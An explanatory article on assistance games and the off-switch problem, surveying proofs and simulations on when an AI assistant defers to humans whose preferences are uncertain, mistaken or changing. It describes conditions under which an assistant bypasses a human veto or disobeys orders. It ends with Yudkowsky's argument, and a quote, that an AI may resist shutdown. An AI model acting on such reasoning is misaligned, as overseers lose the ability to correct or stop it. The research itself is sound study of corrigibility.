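# Whether assistance games survive humans who lack or revise knowledge of their own preferences

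## The assistance game and the human it assumes

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI assistant that works for a person without knowing what that person wants. The two players, a human and an assistant (often called the robot), receive the same reward. The human knows from the start which outcomes earn reward, and the assistant has to infer this from what the human does. A group around Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley proposed the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It was meant to formalize the alignment problem, which is how to build machines whose actions serve the people they work for. Most of the early results assume a human who knows her own reward and whose reward does not change. Real people order things they regret, find out what they like by trying it, change their minds, and sometimes have no view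 until someone asks for one. It is an open question how much of the model depends on the idealized human, and the answer differs depending on how people depart from that ideal.

A reward function assigns a number to each step from one state, through an action, to the next state. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gives the example of a person in a garden, for whom smelling a rose has a positive reward, though not a hundred times in a row, and pricking a finger on a thorn has a negative one. The value of being in the garden is a separate quantity. It depends on all the rewards still to come, and so on whether the person is about to get married or begin a long prison sentence. A player in the game tries to maximize the total of these rewards.

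The assistant does not know the reward function, so it starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. When the human acts, the assistant revises these probabilities by Bayesian updating. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that the human would have acted as she did if that candidate were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The revised probabilities are the posterior.

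### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these parts:

- S, a set of world states, which both players can see;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters θ, which are static and which only the human observes;
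- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players share;
- P₀, the prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players observe the state, act, receive the shared reward and see each other's actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy depends on θ and the history of play, while the assistant's depends only on the history. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes expected discounted reward.

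Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which gave the game its older name, also infers a reward function from behavior, but it treats the person as acting alone. In the game, she has a reason to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a task about office supplies, in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items of her choice. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human who thought only of her own two items would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. In the optimal solution, she does so whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower boundary, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) = 51, the same as a mixed pair followed by 50 of each. At θ = 0.49, she gives up 0.02 in value on her own turn and gains about 4 on the assistant's.

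The teaching is therefore worthwhile, but it requires a human who can tell a θ of 0.44, where she should make two staples, from a θ of 0.45, where she should not.

### One planner in place of two players

Games in which each player has private information are very hard to solve in general, because each player must reason about what the other has seen, and those private histories lengthen with every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by introducing an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a decision rule, which is a table that lists an action for each possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for her actual θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with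 two cooks, where the rule might be "bread if she wants a sandwich, tomatoes if she wants soup". The coordinator sees which ingredient she chooses and updates a belief about θ.

That turns the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single planner faces a partly hidden state. This POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states. The assistant can therefore play optimally while remembering only the current state and its posterior over θ.

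This argument relies on the human's knowledge of θ in two ways. She must know θ to find her row in the table, and θ must be her only private information. She learns it once, at the start, and the assistant sees everything that happens afterward, so the hidden state never grows. If she instead discovered her preferences through experiences the assistant could not see, her private information would be a growing record of those experiences. The table would then need a row for every possible record, and the 2016 theorem does not cover that case.

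Malik and colleagues use the same fact to speed up the computation. The number of possible decision rules is |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ|, so a cook with four actions has 16 rules for two recipes and over a million for ten. Because the human is "a full information agent", a planner can calculate her best reply for each θ and discard all the other rules. Their method also allows for a noisily rational human, who picks better actions more often than worse ones. It still assumes that she knows θ, because the noise affects only her choice of action and the values that guide the choice still come from the true θ.

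The coordinator involves a second idealization, that someone can program both players, which the 2016 paper admits is "clearly infeasible in reality". Some later work therefore fixes a model of the human and solves for the assistant alone, which is again a single-agent POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this for an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. Its modeled human need not be optimal, but she can see the goal house, which is hidden from the assistant.

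A smaller example shows what her knowledge is worth. An assistant must book trip A or trip B. The preferred trip earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the prior puts probability 0.7 on A. Left alone, the assistant should book A, and it will be right 70% of the time. Now let a human who knows θ make a request first. If she prefers B she asks for B with probability 1, and if she prefers A she asks for B with probability 0. After a request for B, the posterior probability that she prefers B is

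(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0) = 1.

A request for A is equally conclusive, so the assistant is right every time. Its expected reward rises from 0.7 to 1, and the whole gain comes from the cases in which the prior favored the wrong trip. The calculation represents the informed human as the pair of numbers 1 and 0, and different numbers would change both the posterior and the gain.

### What "provably beneficial" was meant to prove

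Russell presents the game as one way of carrying out three principles for the design of machines:

1. The machine's purpose is to maximize the realization of human values.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those values are.
3. Machines can learn about human values by observing the choices that people make.

The uncertainty in the second principle gives the assistant a reason to ask, wait and accept correction. The human's self-knowledge matters for the third principle, because an assistant can learn about values from choices only to the extent that the choices depend on those values.

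The phrase "provably beneficial" is stronger than the theorems behind it. Russell claims that in some cases the human's expected reward is higher when an assistant that solves the game is available than when it is not, whatever her reward function is. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) states the result more cautiously, saying that the assistant has nonnegative value to the human under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of candidates to which the prior gives a nonzero probability. In the trip example, an assistant that started with probability 0 on B would stay at 0 however plainly she asked, because it would multiply that 0 by whatever the request implied. A companion theorem concerns the assistant's incentive to let a human switch it off.

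If the human knows her reward function, why doesn't she just type it in? Russell replies that by "know" he means only acting as if one knows, just as English speakers "know" the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" without being able to state the rule. The model therefore requires her choices to follow θ in every situation the game reaches, even among options she has never met, but it doesn't require her to understand or describe her preferences. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell describes a human who acts "(roughly)" in accordance with her preferences, and much depends on how far her actions may depart from them.

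Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, discussed this point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He called CIRL the simplest base case of an assistance game and said that how realistic the assumption is depends on what θ stands for. If θ is something like a person's welfare, in the moral philosopher's sense, it may well be static, but it is not reasonable to say that she observes it at the start. If θ is more like how she feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about her behavior are more reasonable, but θ is not static.

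### The informed human in recent work

The assumption is still standard ten years after the first paper. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note that assistance games usually take too long to solve while a robot is at work, and they identify a class of games in which the assistant can learn the human's goal from a single action.

The example is a building task with two possible target shapes. Two blocks already stand in a stack; the human adds a third, and the assistant adds the last. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants the first shape and places her block at the side. An assistant that models her as working alone assumes she would certainly do this if she wanted the first shape, and would do it half the time if she wanted the second. If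 its prior on the first shape was b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. In that case the assistant puts the last block on top and finishes the wrong shape, and no move by the human could have prevented it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's own assistant assumes that she chose her action to be understood. Building on top would have been a costless signal that she wanted the other shape, so a block at the side signals the side shape, and the assistant's posterior on that shape goes to 1. They call this assistant corrigible because she can steer it to either goal from any starting prior. The theorem covers games in which every goal has its own costless signal, in the limit of perfectly rational players. By the game's definition, only the human observes θ.

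The result depends heavily on her knowing what she wants, since one action is enough to make the assistant certain. The assistant would be just as certain if she set her block at the side before deciding between the shapes. Earlier critics had worried that assistants of this type depend too much on the human's intention to teach, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such an assistant at least responds more to what she does. That is a fair answer for someone who has a goal and signals it clumsily, but it does little for someone who doesn't have a goal yet.

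In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), let θ differ from round to round instead of staying fixed. The human still sees each new θ before she acts, and the whole sequence is settled before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect it. Where preferences may instead depend on earlier rounds, they prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well.

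These models require the human to know what she values, but not which action is best. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, the human has a utility function but cannot find for herself the acts that would improve her situation, so she plays with the assistant.

### Four ways the assumption can fail

Suppose the traveler asks for trip B. In the model, this request simply reports a settled preference, but that assumption may be wrong in four different ways.

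She may have made a preference error. In that case, her θ is fixed and favors A, but her request does not serve it because she misread the dates or reasoned badly about the connections. Russell's standard example is a chess player who loses the game. A naive observer would conclude from the fatal move that the player preferred to lose.

She may still be learning her preferences. Again a fixed θ exists, but she has been to neither place and is finding out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a person who tries different arrangements of a desk to see which works. An assistant that assumes she is noisily rational will conclude that she likes whatever she is trying. In the paper's model, the human discovers her reward only by receiving it, while the assistant sees her choices but never the reward.

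Or her preferences may have changed. She preferred A last month and prefers B now, and neither request was a mistake. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. They model such changes with a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), a decision model in which θ can change over time and the assistant's actions can influence it. If the assistant had shown the traveler photographs of B for a week, it might have created the preference it then satisfied.

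Finally, the traveler may construct her preference as she answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate, and they express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or name a price. If the traveler would have said A to a differently worded question, and nothing about her determines which answer was the true one, the assistant has no hidden θ to infer.

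The assistant may see the same behavior in all these cases, a request for B today and perhaps a request for A next month. The cases differ in whether the first request was a mistake. A person who erred or was still learning already had a preference that the request failed to match. A person whose preferences changed asked for what she preferred both times, and a person who constructed her answer may have had no earlier preference for it to match. The literature does not always distinguish these cases. Chan and colleagues introduce their problem by saying that preferences change with experience, although the reward in their model is fixed and only the human's knowledge of it changes. Carroll and colleagues let θ stand for a person's whole "cognitive state", including beliefs and emotions, so a DR-MDP can describe someone who learns a fact as well as someone who acquires a taste. Kanwal and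 Tran report that choosing alters later preferences most often when the initial ones were weak or uncertain, which makes the difference between construction and change one of degree.

### Three senses of survival

Whether the assistance game survives such a human depends on which part of it one hopes to keep.

At a minimum, the game must remain well defined, so that "the best pair of policies" still has a meaning. It does under preference error and preference learning, because a fixed θ still assigns every outcome a score, even if neither player can determine that score. Under preference change, the game may not remain well defined. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, and in that case someone must decide which reward function to use before "optimal" has a meaning. When a preference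 is constructed, there may be no standard to apply until the assistant asks the person what they prefer.

One could also require that a human and an assistant who are not programmed jointly can still find good policies with a feasible amount of computation. Even when the human sees every θ, the efficient algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee in the long run only a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP equals NP, and most theorists believe these two classes of computational problems are different. A less informed human may add to this shortfall but does not cause it.

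In the most demanding sense, assistance games survive if their guarantees still hold, for example that the assistant has nonnegative value to the human or that it has no incentive to resist her control. In their basic form, these theorems assume that she knows θ. When that assumption fails, the conclusions may still be true, but the original proofs no longer support them, and someone has to prove them from weaker premises or find a counterexample.

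## Proofs about switching the assistant off

An assistant with a fixed goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can achieve nothing once someone has switched it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether an assistant that is unsure of the human's reward has a reason to leave the switch alone. They studied a small assistance game with a single decision. The assistant has an action in mind, such as booking a trip, which is worth an amount U to the human. She knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can do one of the following:

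- act at once, without consulting her, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the plan and wait, which yields U if she lets the plan go ahead and 0 if she switches the assistant off.

As in any assistance game, the players share the payoff, so the assistant places no value on staying on for its own sake. In this game, it defers by waiting for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

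### Why an informed veto is worth waiting for

A human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0. This is never worse than acting, which yields U, or switching off, which yields 0, so waiting cannot be worse on average either.

The size of the advantage depends on two quantities. Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which the action is good, and L the expected loss from the cases in which it is bad, each weighted by its probability. Acting yields G − L. Waiting for an informed human yields G, because her veto removes the losses. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the amount by which waiting beats the better of the other two options:

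Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

This is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then G is 6 and L is 4. Acting yields 2 on average, and waiting yields 6. The difference of 4 is L, the expected loss that her veto prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff. Here the information is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive or negative. The assistant gains from waiting only because her decision depends on U. If lightning switched the assistant off instead, and was as likely to strike before a good action as before a bad one, waiting to see whether it struck would never have a higher expected payoff than the better of acting immediately and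 switching off.

Waiting must also not reduce the human's utility. In the example, a delay that reduced it by more than 4 would cancel the incentive. The human's decision must also be the assistant's only source of information about U. The paper notes that an assistant with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. This possibility leads to the problem of fully updated deference.

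### A human who misjudges

Now let the human misjudge the action with probability q, whether it is good or bad. Waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 + 0.4 × q × (−10) = 6 − 10q.

Acting still yields 2, so the assistant has no incentive to wait once q reaches 0.4. Above that, an assistant that maximizes her expected reward will bypass her. In general, when acting looks better than switching off, the break-even error rate is L/(G + L). If the stakes are equal on both sides, this is the probability that the action is bad. Here, an assistant that acts without asking will be wrong 40% of the time, so it should consult anyone who is wrong less often. If it were 90% sure the action was good, it should consult only someone who is wrong less than 10% of the time.

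The original paper models errors differently. Its noisily rational human lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how noisy she is. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her decision approaches a coin toss. When U is +10 or −10, β has to reach about 25 before she errs 40% of the time. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

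Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The term on the right is the loss her overruling would cause if it were unrelated to U. The term on the left is the gain from its being related to U, which grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the child an off switch. An assistant that is certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might err, and is at best indifferent about waiting for someone who never does.

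The failed premise is that the human always judges the sign of U correctly. A designer could try to compensate by making the assistant less certain, which raises Δ. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the assistant delivers less value once its uncertainty exceeds what the evidence warrants, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. In the example above, a designer could make the assistant believe that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. It would then wait for a human with an error rate of 45%, and she would receive 1.5 on average instead of the 2 she would have received if it had acted.

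A noisily rational human also errs mostly when little is at stake, whereas a person who is wrong about what kind of work or company suits her may err most when the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of errors and any belief about U. It replaces the erring human with a rational player whose utility function is randomly either the true one or the true one with its sign reversed. Since the human has only two options, choosing the worse one is the same as maximizing the reversed function.

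The assistant's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. (The main theorem, as printed, has her chances of being right and wrong about a bad action mixed up; the proof has them the right way round.) Waiting is better than acting when her correct vetoes prevent more loss than her mistaken vetoes forgo in gains.

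Mistaken approvals do not affect that comparison, because the assistant would have acted anyway. If the human approves everything, waiting yields 2, the same as acting. If she catches every bad action but vetoes good ones with probability q, waiting yields 6(1 − q), so the assistant has an incentive to wait as long as q is below two thirds. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass her only when she vetoes too readily, although it also has little reason to wait for someone who approves too readily.

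Wängberg and colleagues give a formula for when an assistant should defer, but they do not claim to restore deference. They say plainly that the assistant will not let a human decide if it believes she is too irrational to know what is good for her. In half the branches of their game, the two players have directly opposed payoffs, although the assistant is still trying to help. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who errs is not trying to minimize her own utility, and that the assistant in that game never learns her preferences. In their own version, the human first sends a message listing choices, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. From these, the assistant forms a probability distribution over her possible utility functions, then decides whether to wait before trying a new recipe.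 As in the earlier results, uncertainty is necessary for the assistant to defer to a human who errs, but not sufficient.

### What the theorem assumes about the assistant

Even a small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for an assistant to act without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts Russell's example of Rob, an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright yields 40 on average, while waiting for an accurate answer yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, waiting yields 40.5 − 41ε, which drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

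| Assistant's belief about U | Acting | Waiting for an informed human | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (probability 0.6) or −10 (0.4) | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| Uniform from −40 to 60 (Russell's original hotel) | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 (Neth's variant) | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Alice's answer might mislead because the line is bad, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, there is some prior under which Rob is confident enough to book without asking.

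Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask if his prior is reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers find it hard to write down a correct reward function, and a correct prior over reward functions may be just as hard to write down. A bad prior does no harm if Alice is perfectly reliable and the prior leaves some chance that she would object, but if she can err, it can lead Rob to carry out an irreversible plan without asking her.

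Neth also finds a flaw in comparing deference to receiving free information. Someone who receives free information can ignore it, but an assistant that defers cannot hear "no" and book the hotel anyway. At an error rate of 2%, deferring yields 39.68, while listening and then deciding for itself would yield 40, because Rob would book the hotel regardless of what Alice said. Rob therefore has a reason to avoid being bound by her answer, but still no reason to avoid hearing it.

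The argument also assumes that the assistant maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization (Bayesian updating). Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them, and so do some agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and Neth argues that an assistant that gives any probability to updating wrongly will face some situations where it should refuse information.

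These two assumptions matter less in the basic game than the assumption about Alice. If she knows U and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U. To justify waiting, the assistant needs only a rule against choosing a plan that is sometimes worse and never better, not expected utility or Bayesian updating. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the objection about information applies when the assistant hears Alice's answer and keeps the final decision, while misleading answers are the problem when her decision is binding. The proof for the binding off switch therefore depends most on Alice having access to her actual preferences, and Neth proposes no solution for cases where she lacks it.

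*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a longer paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, answers a list of criticisms that closely match Neth's. In response to the criticism about computation, it reports 1,000 simulated cases in which an assistant saw 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to wait. An assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never waited, but assistants that approximated the full posterior did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. This is good evidence that deference doesn't need exact updating, but it doesn't refute Neth's point that deference is not guaranteed. The paper also proves that a human has no incentive to lie to an assistant that shares her goals, but the proof doesn't cover a person who deceives herself, because she is not responding to an incentive. The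 paper concedes that it is an open question whether an assistant will go on updating correctly over time.

### A human who knows less than the assistant

Someone who has never taken a trip like the one on offer may not know what U is. Suppose she knows only what the assistant knows, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She will approve it, so waiting has an expected value of 2, the same as acting. The assistant loses nothing by waiting, but has no reason to prefer it.

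Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version of this. In their game, each player sees only part of the state that determines U. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never waits in some optimal pair of policies. If the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, it always waits in some optimal pair, even if the human doesn't know U. The second result weakens the original premise considerably, since the human need not know her own preferences provided she has all the information the assistant has and uses it rationally.

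She does have to use it rationally. If she has a hunch about the action that is wrong 45% of the time and she follows it, she is the misjudging human with q = 0.45, and waiting yields 1.5. If she knows how unreliable the hunch is, she will notice that the action is still about 55% likely to be good even when she has a bad feeling about it. She will then approve the action whatever her hunch, and waiting yields 2. Ignorance of her own preferences can therefore remove the incentive to wait, but reversing that incentive requires misplaced confidence.

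The harder case is one in which each player knows something that the other does not. A person can be entirely clear about what she values and still not know the value of a particular action, because that also depends on facts about the world. In Garber and colleagues' main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained some code and knows whether it is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

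| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing from being asked. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, and the human responds as before, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and her preferences are fixed.

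Better information is a reliable fix only when it is complete. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, there is again an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits. In the file example, a single message naming the type of code is enough, and the expected payoff rises to 2. Partial improvements can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which one extra message for the assistant changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

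More information never lowers the expected payoff when both players act optimally. Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human can still be a problem, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. If the payoff leaves something out, an assistant that bypasses her to maximize it also removes her chance to object. They do not know how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

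### Options the human cannot rank

In all of these games U is a single number, so the human always has a preference between going ahead and stopping, even if she doesn't know what it is. But a trip might be both more exciting and more exhausting than staying at home, and she may have no settled way to weigh excitement against exhaustion. Whether human values are incommensurable in this way is a philosophical question. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* works out what follows for the off switch if they are.

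The paper gives the human two utility functions. When she must choose between options that the two functions rank differently, she combines them using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next, so she may choose a trip today and refuse it tomorrow. These reversals are not mistakes, and she always picks an option that is better on both functions. But an assistant that assumes a single utility function will interpret her reversals as errors, and they will look worst where her values conflict most. If it is also certain of that single function, it will never wait for her to decide. The paper concludes that current methods for training AI systems on human choices share this defect, because they usually require people to pick one option.

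The human violates the premise of completeness, which is that she can rank any two options. The proposed repair lets her say that she cannot rank them and has the assistant track both utilities. When consulted, she approves a new option only if it is better by both utilities, and otherwise keeps things as they are. The paper then claims that waiting for a rational human is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better by both utilities.

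Even if that were true, it would restore less than the original theorem provided. Suppose the assistant knows that the trip would bring the human +3 in excitement and −1 in rest. Acting yields (3, −1), and waiting yields (0, 0) because she declines. Neither option dominates the other, so the assistant may either wait or act.

When the assistant is uncertain, the claim appears to be false. If the trip is worth (+3, −1) or (−1, +3) with equal probability, the human would decline it in both cases, so waiting yields (0, 0). Acting yields (+1, +1) on average, which is better on both counts. The result is the same with normal distributions, which the paper uses. If the two values are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, acting yields an average of 1 on each count and waiting yields about 0.91. The proof treats waiting as if it secured the better outcome on each count separately,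 but it doesn't when the human declines whenever her values conflict. Uncertainty gave the assistant its reason to wait in the original game, but here it gives the assistant a reason to go ahead with something she would have refused in either case.

The paper repairs the shutdown command differently, by giving obedience to it lexical priority. The assistant compares options first by whether they comply and considers the task only to break ties. A finite bonus for compliance, however large, would not be enough, because the benefits of enough tasks could outweigh it. Lexical priority makes the assistant switch off when told to, however little the human understands her other preferences. But the assistant then obeys because the priority is stipulated, and no longer because her command is evidence about what is good for her. The paper also assumes that noise affects only her choices about the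 task, arguing that a preference about shutdown is simple enough for a fallible person to get right. An assistant built this way would stop the car for the toddler, and the paper relies on the surrounding infrastructure to bring the machine to a safe state then.

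## Proofs and simulations on obeying mistaken orders

An off switch lets a human give only one instruction, to stop, but most instructions are more specific. A person might tell an assistant to book a particular trip or take a certain road, and if she has made a mistake, the assistant could do what she should have asked for. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out how much she would gain from an assistant that does this. They note that a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual mode by accident.

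### What a disobedient assistant can gain

In their model, the human gives orders and only the assistant acts. At each step both players see the state s, the human orders an action o, and the assistant carries out an action a, which may or may not be o. As in the standard game, only the human knows θ, and here the assistant learns about it from her orders. The reward is

R(s, a; θ) = θᵀφ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) lists the features of an action, such as the price of a trip and the length of the flight, and θ gives the weight of each feature. The assistant's actions do not affect which choices come up later. Two quantities describe how it behaves:

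- Obedience is the probability that a = o.
- Autonomy advantage is the average of R(s, a; θ) − R(s, o; θ), the extra reward the human receives compared with what she would get from an assistant that carries out every order.

A blindly obedient assistant has an autonomy advantage of zero by definition, so any gain requires some disobedience. The optimal assistant averages θ over its posterior and picks the action that scores highest under that average. In expectation, it never does worse than a blindly obedient one, because it could always choose to obey.

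Milli and colleagues prove that this assistant obeys blindly if and only if the human is rational. If she is, every θ that could have led to her order ranks the ordered action first. The average of those θs ranks it first too, so the assistant obeys. If she sometimes errs, and the prior gives some probability to the true θ, the assistant eventually learns θ well enough to recognize her errors. In the limit, it obeys only when the ordered action is the best one available. Its advantage is then the full difference in value between what a rational person would have ordered and what she ordered. A person who gives worse orders therefore gains more in the end, but her orders reveal less about θ, so the assistant takes longer to learn from them.

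The trip example, with its prior of 0.7 on A, shows the reasoning for a single request. Suppose the human now names the trip she really prefers with probability p. After a request for B, the probability that she prefers B is

0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)).

This exceeds one half only when p is above 0.7.

| p | Probability of B after a request for B | Trip the assistant then books | Right if it always obeys | Right if it plays optimally |
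|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | B | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | A | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | A | 50% | 70% |

At p = 0.6 the assistant ignores the request, and its autonomy advantage is 0.1. At p = 0.8 it complies, even though she is not perfectly rational. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about a series of orders. Suppose she faces the same choice repeatedly, with a fresh chance of error each time. One request for A raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.90. If she then asks for B, the probability falls back to 0.7, and the assistant books A.

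### Simulations with a wrong model

Averaging over every possible θ takes a lot of computation, so Milli and colleagues simulated an assistant that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. Each simulation had 10 actions with 10 features, and the features and the weights in θ were drawn from normal distributions. The human was noisily rational with β = 2, so if one action was worth 2 more than another, she was about 2.7 times as likely to order it. The assistant earned more than one that obeyed every order. As it learned, it obeyed less and its advantage approached the maximum.

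An assistant that estimates θ by maximum likelihood is unusually obedient at the start. If the size of θ is capped, it follows the first order whenever some θ would make that order best, and it follows any first order that another assistant acting on an estimate of θ would follow. It also takes the same actions if its designer has misjudged how noisy the human is. In the trip example, it would book whatever she first asked for, whatever the exact value of p, as long as p was above 0.5. At p = 0.6 it loses 0.1 compared with optimal play. But an optimal assistant with p wrongly set at 0.6 when it was 0.9 would lose 0.2, because it would always book A.

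Milli and colleagues then gave the assistant the wrong set of features. When it lacked features that mattered to the human, it obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could fall below zero, meaning the human would have been better off with an assistant that always obeyed. For example, if a traveler avoids noisy hotels and the assistant has no data on noise, her orders will look like mistakes about price or location. Irrelevant extra features made the assistant more obedient, because it had more ways to make sense of an order, and it still reached the maximum advantage in the end.

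The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether it would have obeyed if it had estimated the human's preferences from that order alone. If the share it would have obeyed is well below one, its model probably leaves something out, so it obeys all later orders. In the simulations, this assistant did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually build robots that decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now robots should err toward obedience.

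The simulations support this advice for one kind of human, whose errors are random and who knows θ exactly. Someone who consistently overrates short flights would keep ordering them, and the assistant would infer that she values them and obey. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational.

### Fully updated deference

The same mathematics is a problem for people who want an assistant to remain under human control. Suppose p = 0.8 and the assistant has seen five more requests for A than for B. It now gives A a probability of 99.96%, and the human would have to ask for B six times in a row before it complied. Once an assistant has learned all it can from the human, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer to her. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

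*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem with an AI that has three theories about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off. The AI now knows that blue was wrong but not which other theory is right. Letting the humans take over looks better than guessing, since they will pursue what they really want. But it looks even better to resist shutdown, find out which theory is right and then act on it.

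In the exchange the post reports, Yudkowsky argues that the AI stops deferring while still uncertain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its doubts. It can also foresee this moment and protect itself in advance. For such a system, Yudkowsky writes, "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down".

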